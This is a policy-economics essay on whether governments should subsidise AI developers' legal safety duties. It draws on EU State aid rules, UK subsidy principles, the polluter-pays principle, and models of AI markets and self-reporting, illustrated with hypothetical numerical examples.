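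A subsidy paid in advance adds much less to a firm's incentive to comply than the same sum paid on proof of compliance. Suppose the state gives every firm *s* at the start of the year and recovers it only from firms it catches not complying. A firm that complies has a net cost of *c − s*. A firm that does not comply receives *s* and expects to lose *q*(*F + s*), so a firm complies only when *c* is no more than *q*(*F + s*). With a 10 per cent chance of detection, an advance of $500,000 adds $50,000 to the incentive to comply, whereas payment on proof adds the full $500,000.

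A government might subsidize compliance even if fines could do the same job, partly because a fine can't take more than the firm has. Courts are also reluctant to impose ruinous penalties for missing paperwork, so doubling the statutory maximum may not double what firms expect to pay. Raising *q* costs money too, because it takes inspectors. A subsidy can sometimes raise *q* by itself. If the state pays for an audit and chooses the auditor, it learns things about the developer that it would otherwise have missed. Over a longer period, a subsidy also differs from a fine in making the industry cheaper to enter.

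### One hundred firms

A hypothetical example shows how quickly deadweight builds up. Suppose a hundred firms owe the same duty, which costs each of them $1 million to meet, and the penalty for ignoring it is $5 million. The firms differ in how likely they are to be caught. For 85 of them the chance is at least 20 per cent, so the expected penalty is at least $1 million and they comply. The other fifteen break the law because their expected penalty is less than the cost of complying. Ten of these have at least a 10 per cent but less than a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and five have less than a 10 per cent chance.

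The state now offers to refund half the cost to every firm that complies. The ten firms in the middle face a net cost of $500,000 and an expected penalty of at least that much, so they comply too. The last five still don't. The state pays $500,000 to each of 95 firms, or $47.5 million in total, and gets ten more firms to comply. That is $4.75 million for each additional firm, nearly five times what compliance costs. The other 85 firms receive $42.5 million, or 89 per cent of the money, for what they would have done anyway.

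Doubling the penalty to $10 million would have led the same 95 firms to comply. A firm with a 10 per cent chance of being caught would then expect to lose $1 million, which is what it costs to comply. The state would pay no grants and occasionally collect a fine from the five firms that still refused.

A state that could identify the ten firms in the middle would need only $5 million. But officials can't tell them from the others until they break the law, and the 85 have reason to claim they need help too. If officials paid only the firms that had missed the deadline, more firms would miss the next one.

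These figures depend heavily on how many firms would comply without the grant. If 40 firms complied without it and 60 with it, the state would spend $30 million for 20 extra compliers, or $1.5 million each, and the deadweight share would fall to two-thirds. If 98 complied without it and 99 with it, the state would spend $49.5 million to gain one extra complier. Large frontier developers are probably closer to the second case, and smaller ones in California, which SB 53's penalty does not reach, may be closer to the first. Nobody can measure this well, because each group has only a handful of companies and there is no large sample to compare them with.

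Economists treat the $42.5 million as a transfer rather than a waste, because the firms still have it. They count the $10 million that the ten new compliers spend on compliance, plus the cost of public funds, which is the economic loss from raising each dollar of tax, beyond the dollar itself. If that loss is 30 cents on the dollar, it comes to $14.25 million here, so the real cost is $24.25 million, or about $2.4 million for each extra complier. An economist would approve the scheme if each extra firm's compliance were worth more than that to the public. But this calculation values a dollar held by a shareholder the same as a dollar in the treasury, which is incompatible with a gift clause. A judge following the Gilmore rule would object to the payments to all 95 firms, including the ten whose behaviour changed.

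### The incentive effect in EU law

EU law makes additionality a condition of granting a subsidy. The EU treaties generally forbid member states to give selected companies help, known as State aid, that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. The European Commission can approve exceptions, and one thing it looks for is an incentive effect, meaning that the aid changes the recipient's behaviour. The Commission's *Guidelines on State aid for climate, environmental protection and energy 2022* (2022) contain the most explicit treatment of firms that already have a legal duty.

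Under these guidelines, aid has an incentive effect if it leads a firm to do something that it would not have done without the money, or would have done in a more limited or different way. Aid must not cover the costs of an activity the firm would carry out anyway. Member states have to describe what would happen with the aid and what would probably happen without it. The Commission wants evidence from the time of the firm's decision, such as board documents, internal business plans and financial forecasts. If a firm starts work before applying for aid, the Commission will in principle reject the aid, because the firm has generally shown that it didn't need any. This rule would count against the major AI developers, which adopted safety frameworks early.

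Under paragraph 32, aid that merely covers the cost of adapting to EU standards has, "in principle, no incentive effect". The Commission assumes that firms will obey the law, so a firm cannot win aid by arguing that it would otherwise break it. Economists would compare the 100-firm scheme with what the firms would actually do without it and find ten extra compliers. Compared with what the law requires, as in paragraph 32, the scheme adds nothing. The Commission's baseline wrongly predicts that fifteen of the hundred firms would comply without aid, but it is still a sensible rule for a funder because, like the Gilmore rule, it does not reward firms for being hard to regulate.

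Under paragraph 32, a member state can still pay a firm to go beyond the EU standard. It can pay a firm to meet a standard that the EU has adopted but that is not yet in force, if the firm finishes the investment at least 18 months before the standard takes effect. It can also pay firms to meet its own mandatory standards where these are stricter than the EU's, or where the EU has none.

The exception for national standards is odd if additionality is the only concern, because a German factory is just as bound by a German law as by an EU one, and just as likely to obey it. The Commission allows the exception because it does not want to discourage member states from setting stricter rules. A country that could not help its firms pay for cleaner factories might decide not to demand more than its neighbours do. The exception therefore lets some aid go to firms that would have complied anyway,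 to encourage stricter national laws.

All of this concerns environmental standards, and the guidelines contain no rule for AI safety obligations. By analogy, though, a French subsidy that helped a developer run the model evaluations required by the AI Act would only cover the cost of adapting to an EU standard. The American state laws would be treated differently because Congress has passed no federal standard for frontier developers, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble national standards in an area where the EU has none. A state that followed the Commission's reasoning could offer to share the cost of an audit to make a strict audit law easier to pass. That is a better argument for an Illinois subsidy than any claim that developers would otherwise ignore the law, but it applies only before the legislature votes, and Illinois has already enacted its audit requirement.

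The 18-month rule would also exclude most early help for AI firms. The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, so a developer would have had to finish by 1 July 2026, and the governor signed the act only that month. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 2024 and only some of its duties are delayed, so on a literal reading the exception would not apply. Even if officials counted from the dates when the duties start, the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems would have been 2 June 2026, before the postponement took effect. For systems embedded in regulated products, it would be 2 February 2027. The long lead time makes sense for a factory, which may need years to replace a furnace, but an AI developer can arrange an audit in months, so a rule written for AI could reasonably use a shorter one.

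The European Commission applies the same logic to the amount of aid as to the incentive effect. It generally limits aid to the net extra cost, the difference between the firm's expected profits from the project it would carry out with the aid and from the one it would carry out without it. If the firm would have obeyed the law anyway, the two projects are the same and the net extra cost is zero.

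The Commission will skip this calculation if firms compete for the aid in an open auction, since each firm then has a reason to ask for as little as it needs. Auctions work well when nobody would build the project without aid, but they would fail badly for a duty that firms already owe. In the 100-firm example, the 85 that comply anyway could bid one dollar, while the ten in the middle might need up to $500,000. If the state auctioned ten grants, firms among the 85 would win them all, and the state would spend $10 without getting any more firms to comply. The guidelines also require enough bidders for real competition, and a scheme for frontier developers could hardly attract that many.

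The incentive effect rule binds member states, but funding that the EU manages centrally, outside any member state's control, is not State aid. One example is the EU Innovation Fund, from which the Commission chose 77 net-zero technology projects to receive about €3.4 billion, according to Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The EU could in principle fund AI Act compliance from its own budget without passing the State aid test, although such grants have their own rules. Free testing in the new EU-level sandbox would probably fall outside the test too, while the same testing in a national sandbox might not. Small sums are also exempt, because a member state can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval. That is within the range that Renda and colleagues gave for setting up a quality management system, so the exemption could cover most of a small firm's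 initial cost.

Larger payments often rely on the General Block Exemption Regulation, which lets member states give certain kinds of aid without asking the Commission first. In 2024 member states reported 6,509 measures under it, or 69 per cent of all active aid measures, according to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026). The Commission published a draft replacement on 25 February 2026, took comments until 23 April, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year so that it could enter into force on 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have done so by early December, and on 27 November Legal 500 still described the new regulation as expected to enter into force in early 2027. The present regulation expires at the end of December, according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*.

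The draft would make the counterfactual less important. Under the present regulation, officials typically compare the cost of a project with the cost of what the firm would otherwise have done, and limit the aid to the difference. White & Case's *EU State aid reform continues in the energy sector* explains that the draft would let them apply a percentage to the project's total eligible investment cost instead. Suppose a cleaner furnace costs €10 million and an ordinary one costs €8 million. The present method caps the aid at €2 million. An illustrative rate of 25 per cent on the total would allow €2.5 million, leaving the firm €500,000 better off than if it had bought the ordinary furnace. In exchange, officials would not have to estimate the cost of the alternative. The Commission seems willing to accept some deadweight to make aid quicker to give, and a government designing AI subsidies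 would face the same choice. The choice matters more for compliance subsidies, because a firm doing only what the law requires has no extra cost, so any aid based on its total cost would be deadweight.

### The British principles

Britain replaced the EU's rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. Public authorities there do not need approval from a body like the Commission. They assess a subsidy themselves against a list of principles, and a competitor or other interested party can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision. The first four principles cover most of the ground in this section:

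- Principle A: the subsidy should pursue a specific policy objective that remedies a market failure or addresses an equity concern, such as regional disadvantage.
- Principle B: it should be proportionate to the objective and limited to what is necessary to achieve it.
- Principle C: it should bring about a change in the recipient's economic behaviour, one that helps to achieve the objective and would not happen without the subsidy.
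- Principle D: it should not normally compensate the recipient for costs it would have funded anyway.

A grant towards mandatory incident reports would easily pass Principle A, because AI accidents harm people outside the company and companies have too little reason to disclose them. But the 50 per cent grant to a hundred firms breaches Principle D for 85 of them, and it looks hard to defend under Principle B because a higher penalty would achieve the same result without spending the $47.5 million.

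None of these principles mentions legal duties, so Britain has no direct equivalent of paragraph 32. The government's guidance tells authorities to consider what would probably happen without the subsidy, and an authority would normally assume that a firm will obey the law. But Principle C, read literally, depends on what would actually happen. An authority with good evidence that a particular firm would not comply could argue that its grant satisfies Principle C, whereas the Commission would reject the same argument. Principle D also allows for exceptions, since it states only that subsidies should "not normally" cover such costs. The British test is therefore closer to the economist's version of additionality and more vulnerable to firms that exaggerate their reluctance to comply.

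### When nobody can say what the firm owes

Every test so far depends on officials knowing what the law requires. This is clear for an incident report, but much less clear for the AI Act's duty to evaluate a model with methods that reflect the "state of the art". The Act doesn't specify a number of tests or hours, so officials may be unable to tell which work goes beyond the duty.

Suppose a developer plans 400 hours of expert testing before releasing a model, and the state pays $500 an hour for another 400 hours, believing that this is extra work. Two years later, a court decides how much testing the law required all along. If it required 300 hours, the developer owed none of the subsidised hours. If it required 700, the developer already owed 300 of them, and $150,000 of the $200,000 grant paid for compliance. If it required 1,000, the developer owed all of them and was breaking the law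 even with the grant. In each case the developer did 400 hours more than it had planned, so an economist would call the grant additional, unless a regulator would soon have forced the developer to do the work. For the Commission or an Arizona judge, the answer would depend on a ruling made after the state signed the contract.

When the duty is vague, the size of the penalty affects how much a subsidy can add. Suppose another round of tests costs a company €1 million and lowers its chance of paying a €300 million EU fine from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. That cuts its expected fine by €3 million, so it will run the tests without a subsidy. If the next round costs the same but lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, it cuts the expected fine by €600,000, and the company would want a subsidy of at least €400,000 to run it. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, a one-point reduction in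 risk is worth only $10,000, too little to justify even the first round. A large fine can therefore push a firm well past the legal minimum when it isn't sure where the minimum is, which leaves less for a subsidy to add. A subsidy can change more where the fine is small, but raising the fine could too.

What counts as "state of the art" also changes. If a government pays one leading developer to invent a better test for dangerous capabilities and the test works, other developers may soon have to use it because it has become part of the state of the art. This is good for the public, since a single grant has raised the standard for the whole industry. But the government would have to stop paying for the test at about the time it succeeds, because a five-year grant that was entirely additional in its first year could be entirely deadweight by its third.

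California's baseline is the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite. The EU has a firmer baseline in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025 and which providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. A government could pay only for work beyond the code. This line would be imperfect, because the code is voluntary and a court might find that the AI Act requires more. It would still be much better than asking each applicant what its duties are, since a firm that wants a grant has a reason to describe them narrowly.

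The cheapest improvement is for the regulator to state how much testing it expects before the government pays any subsidy. Guidance that set a minimum of 500 hours would move the developer in the example from 400 hours to 500 without a grant, and any subsidy could cover only the hours beyond that. Regulators may not know enough yet to choose a sensible number, and a bad one could lead firms to do useless testing. In that case, a government might do better to fund research into what good testing looks like than to fund individual firms' testing.

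Paying too early also complicates enforcement. If a state agency gives a developer $200,000 for 400 hours of "additional" testing, it has put in writing that the law did not require those hours. When the attorney general later sues another developer for testing too little, that developer's lawyers will produce the grant agreement. A funding agency should therefore clear its description of the extra work with the regulator first, and the contract should say that the payment is not evidence of what the law requires. A court might still give the agreement some weight.

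## Who should bear the cost of preventing harm

In the example of the hundred firms, ten obeyed the law only because the state refunded half their costs. The subsidy worked on those ten, but one can still object that the firms should have paid instead of taxpayers. The objection is partly about fairness, because the firms created the danger, and partly about efficiency. If taxpayers cover some of the cost of running a business safely, the business looks cheaper to run than it is, so customers will buy too much from it and investors will put too much money into it.

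### The polluter-pays principle

Environmental policy has the most developed version of this argument, the polluter-pays principle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in 1972 in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects*. Under the principle, polluters should bear the cost of the pollution controls that public authorities require, and the prices of their goods should reflect that cost.

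The polluter-pays principle began as a rule against subsidies, as the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) explains. Under that rule, a paper mill that has to install a filter buys the filter itself and charges more for paper. Its customers then pay what it costs to make paper cleanly, and governments cannot help their own mills undercut foreign ones by buying their filters. Later versions of the principle also charge polluters for the damage that continues after they comply, through taxes, clean-up costs and compensation. A compliance subsidy conflicts with even the original version.

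The polluter-pays principle applies to AI only by analogy, since the OECD defines pollution as the release of substances or energy. Factories also pollute every day, whereas the AI laws mostly concern accidents that may never happen, and the person who does the damage may be a criminal using someone else's model. Environmental policy has dealt with similar problems. In 1989 the OECD extended the principle to accidental pollution and treated the operator as the polluter. The European Commission decided in 1975 that the cost should fall wherever this is simplest to administer and does most for the environment, even if someone else does the damage. For dangerous capabilities, the developer should usually bear the cost, because it can test a model once on behalf of all its users.

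Developers would probably pass much of the cost on. In *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, Fullerton (2001) explained that once everyone has adjusted to a pollution tax in a competitive industry, firms earn the same normal return as before and their customers pay more. He stressed that this leaves out the transition, when firms lose capital and workers lose jobs. If a frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue recovered the full $5 million yearly cost from the earlier example through its prices, a $20 subscription would rise by one cent. The choice is therefore largely between charging AI users and charging taxpayers, some of whom don't use AI.

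Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compared a polluter asking for public help with a robber who wants his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They acknowledged that a factory has a better case for help if it was built far from any town and a town later grew around it. AI developers can't use this defence, because the public did not put itself at risk by moving near an existing hazard.

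### Help during a transition

Two years after adopting the principle, governments agreed on exceptions. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) allows aid if a strict new regime would otherwise cause serious social and economic problems. The aid must go only to industries, areas or plants in severe difficulty, last for a period fixed in advance, and not significantly distort trade. New plants face stricter conditions than existing ones. The recommendation also allows aid for developing new pollution-control technology. It isn't legally binding. Its limits apply to tax advantages as well as grants.

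The World Trade Organization (WTO) once had a similar allowance. Its *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994) originally protected some environmental aid from challenge by other countries. The aid had to be a one-time payment that helped existing facilities adapt to new legal requirements, cover at most 20 per cent of the cost, and be open to every firm that could adopt the new equipment. Firms had to bear the whole cost of running that equipment. The protection lapsed at the end of 1999 because members could not agree to extend it. Apparently no government had ever notified the WTO of a programme under it. Governments can still give such aid, but other countries can challenge its effects, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

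Under the expired rule, a developer that spent $2 million on new compliance systems could have received $400,000 once, and nothing towards its $5 million of recurring costs. Even the one-time payment would have been doubtful for an AI developer. The rule covered only "existing" facilities, meaning those that had operated for at least two years when the new requirement was introduced, and few AI models stay at the frontier that long. It also governed trade in goods, while developers mostly sell services.

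The reason for favouring old plants also applies to AI. A company that built its factory before a law passed could not have planned for the law, but a developer that starts training a model in 2027 knows what California requires and can budget for it. This could justify one-time help for developers already in business when a law passes, but it gives very little support for help with each new model.

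Transitional aid can also last for decades. In 1975, the European Commission let member states cover up to 45 per cent of firms' pollution-control investments. It reduced the ceiling to 15 per cent by 1979 and left it there until the end of 2000, when it fell to zero.

### Taxing harm and paying for less of it

On efficiency, the case against subsidies is less obvious than on fairness, because a subsidy for reducing harm can give a firm exactly the same incentive as a tax on causing it. Let *h* be the amount of harm a firm causes, *π(h)* its profit before any policy, and *t* the tax on each unit of harm. A taxed firm earns:

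*π(h) − th*

Suppose the government instead pays the firm *t* for every unit by which it reduces harm below a baseline *h₀*. The firm then earns:

*π(h) + t(h₀ − h) = π(h) − th + th₀*

The two expressions differ only by *th₀*, which does not depend on what the firm does, so the same level of harm maximises both.

For example, suppose a company's AI products cause ten incidents a year, each doing $100,000 of harm to other people. The company could prevent one incident for $30,000, a second for $80,000, and a third for $130,000. If the government taxes each incident at $100,000, the company prevents two and pays tax on the other eight. It spends $110,000 on prevention and $800,000 on tax, so it is $910,000 worse off. If the government instead pays $100,000 for each incident prevented, the company again prevents two. It receives $200,000 and spends $110,000, so it is $90,000 better off. The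 difference between the two outcomes is $1 million, which is $100,000 for each of the ten original incidents.

The lump sum depends on the baseline, and a baseline of ten treats the company as entitled to cause ten incidents until someone pays it to stop. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, if bargaining is easy, the efficient result does not depend on who holds the entitlement, though the entitlement does decide who pays. A safety duty settles who holds it. If the law already requires the company to prevent two incidents, the baseline is eight, and the company receives no payment for preventing those two. The Arizona Supreme Court's rule on pre-existing duties and the Commission's rule on EU standards can both be read as setting the baseline this way.

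Both instruments also require someone to count the harm. Officials can measure sulphur dioxide from a power station, but they often learn of an AI incident only because the developer reports it. A tax on each reported incident would discourage reporting, and so would a payment for each incident avoided. Paying for something officials can observe, such as an audit, avoids this problem. Kohn reports in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* that the economist Jon Harford showed that subsidies for pollution-control inputs may be efficient when enforcement is costly enough. That is an argument for compliance subsidies, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers should fund an audit that the state could require and inspect.

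### How a subsidy can increase total harm

Taxes and subsidies have opposite effects on the number of companies. In the example, twenty identical companies cause 200 incidents a year. The subsidy cuts the total to 160 at first, but it also makes each company $90,000 a year better off, so new companies enter the industry. If five enter and each also causes eight incidents, the total returns to 200, and a sixth raises it to 208. The tax makes each company $910,000 worse off, so some leave and the total falls further.

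According to Kohn, Baumol and Oates were the first to recognise that paying firms to pollute less can increase total pollution. Kohn explains this with the simplest case, in which every unit of output causes a fixed amount of pollution, so a subsidised firm can pollute less only by producing less. But the payments make the industry profitable, so new firms enter, the price of the product falls, and customers buy more of it. Total output and pollution both rise.

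Later work found that a subsidy can either raise or lower total pollution. Kohn describes simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which a subsidy lowered total emissions because firms polluted less per unit as they shrank, or because new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers. Newcomers to frontier AI also need scarce resources, including enormous amounts of computing power and researchers whom every rival wants to hire. A $400,000 contribution to an audit will not persuade anyone to found a frontier developer. Subsidized entry is a more serious concern for the EU's high-risk AI systems. An average system is worth about €170,000, and a quality management system costs at least €193,000 to set up, so a grant could easily decide whether a firm enters the market.

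The subsidy in the example so far pays for each incident prevented, but most compliance subsidies pay part of the cost of a fixed duty. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, analysed duties of this kind in an industry of many small, identical firms. A tax equal to the harm done by an extra unit of pollution produced the right number of firms, because each newcomer paid for the pollution it added. A uniform limit on each firm's pollution attracted too many firms and left total pollution too high, even without a subsidy, because firms that met the limit paid nothing for their remaining pollution.

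Suppose the law requires each company in the example to prevent two incidents. A newcomer spends $110,000 to comply and pays nothing for the $800,000 of harm it still causes. If the state refunds half its compliance cost, the newcomer escapes $855,000 of the cost it imposes on society. The subsidy accounts for only $55,000 of that, and the rest is harm the newcomer isn't charged for. Lawsuits can make it pay for part of that harm. Spulber's result depends on firms being small, so it fits companies that build products on other firms' models much better than the few that train frontier models.

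### The cost of public funds

The cost of public funds arises because most taxes make people work, save or invest a little less. A tax credit does not avoid this loss, because the government has to replace the revenue or cut spending.

For a scheme that refunds part of a duty's cost, the cost to society of each extra complier is:

*c + λsN/a*

Here *c* is again the cost of complying and *s* the payment, *N* is the number of firms paid, *a* is the number that comply only because of the payment, and *λ* is the loss per dollar raised. In the 100-firm example, *N* is 95 and *a* is 10. With a loss of 30 cents per dollar, each extra firm's compliance must be worth about $2.4 million to the public, the same threshold as before. The table repeats the calculation for the example's other two cases and for a higher loss.

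| Firms complying without the grant | Firms complying with it | Cost per extra complier, 30-cent loss | Cost per extra complier, 50-cent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | $1.45 million | $1.75 million |
| 85 | 95 | $2.43 million | $3.38 million |
| 98 | 99 | $15.85 million | $25.75 million |

The number of firms that would have complied anyway matters much more than the exact loss from taxation. Large frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row.

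A higher penalty that got the same ten firms to comply would cost society only about $1 million per firm, because the state would not have to raise money for grants. If a firm's compliance is worth $1.5 million to the public, the higher penalty is worthwhile but the subsidy isn't. If the risk is a single incident causing $1 billion of damage, a firm's compliance would have to cut the yearly chance of that incident by about a quarter of a percentage point to justify the subsidy. Nobody has measured whether compliance reduces the risk by that much.

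Unlike a subsidy, New York's plan to charge large developers for its AI office reduces the need for general taxation. Each dollar developers pay replaces a dollar of general taxation and saves about 30 cents, provided the charge does little to change how they behave.

### Models of AI markets

Economists have begun to model these choices for AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. The supplier benefits from safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee.

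Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its work benefits every agency but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. This supports sharing the cost, but not necessarily with taxpayers. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the supplier could correct the problem and that higher taxes on the participants could fund part of the subsidy. The OECD has taken a similar position on pollution since 1991, recognising that aid can be compatible with the polluter-pays principle if a well-designed system of charges on polluters funds it.

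The subsidy also has to reach the right company. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety and the supplier provides 60, so each agency adds 40. If a grant leads the supplier to provide 80, each agency adds only 20, and the total is still 100. A grant to the agencies would raise the total because it lowers their cost of adding safety. A grant to the supplier raises safety only when the supplier already provides so much that the agencies add nothing.

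Tsoy also compares subsidies with minimum standards, audits of the supplier and fines for accidents. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. The other three can also raise investment in safety, without extra public money, but they reduce profits, and strict ones could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

These results apply only partly to the duties in California or Illinois. Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect and every company complies, so the model can't show whether a payment would persuade a lawbreaker to comply. It covers everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified answers and excludes catastrophic risk, which is the main subject of the frontier laws. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which makes strict rules look worse than they are. The model is more useful to a government considering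 help for ordinary businesses that use AI.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers racing to build a powerful system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The subsidy lowers the price of computing power, which the developer can use for either purpose.

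They find that a modest discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely. This happens when safety gets much harder to achieve as systems become more capable, because the developer uses enough of its extra computing power on performance to outweigh what it uses on safety. In their equations, if safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used on them, and a 1 per cent gain in performance makes the system 2 per cent less safe, then doubling the computing power used on both multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.7. A 90 per cent chance of avoiding one would fall to about 86 per cent.

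A very large discount on computing power has the opposite effect. Once one developer is so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, it can use its cheap computing power for safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent. But a government would have to choose the winner and pay for its dominance, which runs strongly against the polluter-pays principle. The result also depends on the prize for winning being fixed. A developer that values better performance for its own sake might keep putting computing power into performance even without close rivals.

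Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its competitors often makes matters worse, partly because the competitors respond by cutting corners.

Most compliance subsidies are not discounts on computing power, and a state that pays only for audits leaves the recipient less freedom than the model assumes. But if a developer would have paid for the audit anyway, it can spend the saving on performance, so the grant works like a small discount. A $400,000 grant would have a negligible effect on a frontier race, but subsidies could matter if governments began paying for large evaluations, which can use a great deal of computing power. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at many chosen settings but did not prove them in general, and their model does not let developers enter or leave the race.

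### Reasons to share the cost

One argument for subsidising compliance is that AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. If a model helps researchers find a cheap treatment for a disease, patients gain far more than the developer earns. If developers bear every cost but receive only some of the benefits, society could end up with too little AI. The OECD accepted in 2002 that governments sometimes need subsidies to increase the supply of such benefits. But this is a reason to subsidise the benefits themselves, for example by funding medical research that uses AI. A compliance grant is proportional to a company's compliance costs, so a developer of companion chatbots could receive as much as one working on new drugs. The argument for compliance grants is stronger when the safety work itself helps others, as when one developer invents a test that its competitors can use. This case is close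 to the exception the OECD made in 1974 for new technology.

Supporters can also argue that subsidies are easier to pass. Companies fight taxes and strict rules harder than they fight grants, and Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, noted that a slightly worse policy can be the better choice if a legislature will pass it with far less effort. Like the Commission's reason for allowing aid towards stricter national standards, this argument can justify a subsidy only before the law passes.

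Competition from unregulated rivals is probably the best argument for sharing the cost. Suppose a safety law cuts a company's incidents from ten a year to eight but raises its prices. A fifth of its customers then switch to a foreign competitor, whose product would cause twenty incidents a year if all the company's customers used it. The regulated company now causes 6.4 incidents and the foreign one causes four among the customers who switched, for a total of 10.4, more than before the law. A subsidy that kept those customers from switching would hold the total at eight. Jensen and colleagues note a related danger, that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

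The OECD anticipated this argument in 1972 and recommended that governments bring their standards closer together rather than offset the differences with import levies or export rebates. It later warned that subsidised firms gain an advantage over competitors that meet the same standards without help. If California paid its developers' compliance costs, New York's developers could reasonably demand the same, and both states would pay without either gaining an advantage.

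The argument also holds only if rivals escape the rules. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a foreign developer selling in France has the same duties as a French one. A European developer could still be at a disadvantage when selling outside the EU. Even then, customers are unlikely to leave over a cost of 0.05 per cent of revenue, or perhaps even 1 per cent for a company just over California's $500 million threshold. The mandatory testing that Newsom has proposed could cost much more. A developer asking for a subsidy on these grounds should have to show how much business it would lose, and to whom.

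## Public benefits from incident reports and evaluations

When a developer reports an accident, its competitors can use the report for free to check their own models for the same fault, and regulators can look for a pattern across companies. Such benefits to outsiders are a common reason for spending public money. They raise some doubt about step 3 of the argument against paying, which holds that paying a firm for work it already owes buys the public nothing new. Whether that step holds depends on what each duty produces and who gets to use it.

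### Which duties produce a public good

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues contrast public goods with ocean fish, which anyone can catch but which run out, and with satellite networks, which can serve one more customer without leaving less for the rest but can shut out people who don't pay. They think the safe development of advanced AI might also be a public good, and that companies will spend too little on it because each can benefit from the others' efforts for free.

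Suppose five developers each need to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A good set of tests costs $3 million to build, and each developer would save $1.2 million by using it instead of its own rougher tests. The tests are worth $6 million to the group, but no single developer will spend $3 million to save $1.2 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $600,000 and gains $600,000 overall. But a developer that lets the others build and publish the tests saves the full $1.2 million, so each has a reason to wait. If the largest developer alone stood to save $4 million, it would build the tests without a public grant, so a grant would be wasted.

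The duties in the AI laws differ in whom they benefit. An incident report can warn everyone who runs a similar system. A published test method helps every developer, while the results for one model mainly help the people who use it or might be harmed by its misuse. Internal logs, legal memos and escalation procedures mostly help the firm find its own faults and defend itself in court, although an auditor may later rely on them. A grant that covers a fixed share of compliance costs subsidizes all of these at the same rate, regardless of who benefits.

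Incident reports may not reach the people they could help. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. In the meantime, a rival with the same fault in its model learns nothing from the report unless the Office tells it. Ziosi describes the larger aim of SB 53 as producing evidence for later policy, and the summaries could serve that aim well. Much of the public benefit therefore depends on what officials do after they receive a report, and the state can pay for that work without paying the developer.

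Step 3 is sound when applied to the report itself. Companies undersupply warnings, which gives the state a reason to intervene, but a legal duty to report is already an intervention. Blomquist and colleagues make a related point when they warn that treating AI safety as a shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. Step 3 is not an argument against paying for things no developer is obliged to provide, such as the analysis of reports or a test method that everyone can use.

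### Why a firm keeps an accident to itself

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic theory of self-reporting in 1994. If the fine for a breach is $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in five, a firm that hides its breach expects to lose $200,000. If the state lowers the fine to $199,000 for firms that report themselves, they will report. Breaking the law still costs about as much as before, so firms have little added reason to break it. The state also saves the expense of investigating the firms that report. Robert Innes added in 1999 that prompt reporting allows someone to limit the damage, which matters a good deal if a thief has a model's weights or an agent is still acting on the internet outside its developer's control.

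Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of the fine for firms that promptly find, report and fix their own violations, while still collecting whatever they saved by breaking the law. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, so leniency seems to work best on firms that already expect to be inspected. The agency also refuses leniency for violations that did serious harm, and a state that copied this limit would exclude most of the incidents SB 53 covers.

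The theory fits SB 53 imperfectly for another reason. Kaplow and Shavell's firms confess to breaking the law, but an AI accident need not break any law, and SB 53 does not penalize developers for having one. A developer that reports on time avoids the penalty for failing to report, but it still fears the other consequences of disclosure. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies on incidents that the company allegedly acknowledged, and other developers may have concluded that acknowledging incidents is risky.

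In the earlier example, a developer needed a payment of $2.82 million to file a report that cost $20,000 to write, because it expected the news to cost it $3 million. That calculation assumed that the developer would lose the $3 million only if it reported. More realistically, it would also lose that amount if it hid the accident and was caught, on top of the $1 million penalty. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, hiding the accident costs $800,000 on average, and the necessary payment falls to $2.22 million. Suppose also that $1 million of the $3 million is a fine the state would seek for the lapse behind the accident, and that confidential treatment would cut the total loss to $500,000, since some news would still get out.

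| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $3.02 million | $0.80 million | No |
| State pays for writing the report | $3.00 million | $0.80 million | No |
| State pays $2.22 million | $0.80 million | $0.80 million | Barely |
| State cuts its own fine to $200,000 for those who report | $2.22 million | $0.80 million | No |
| State keeps the report confidential | $0.52 million | $0.80 million | Yes |
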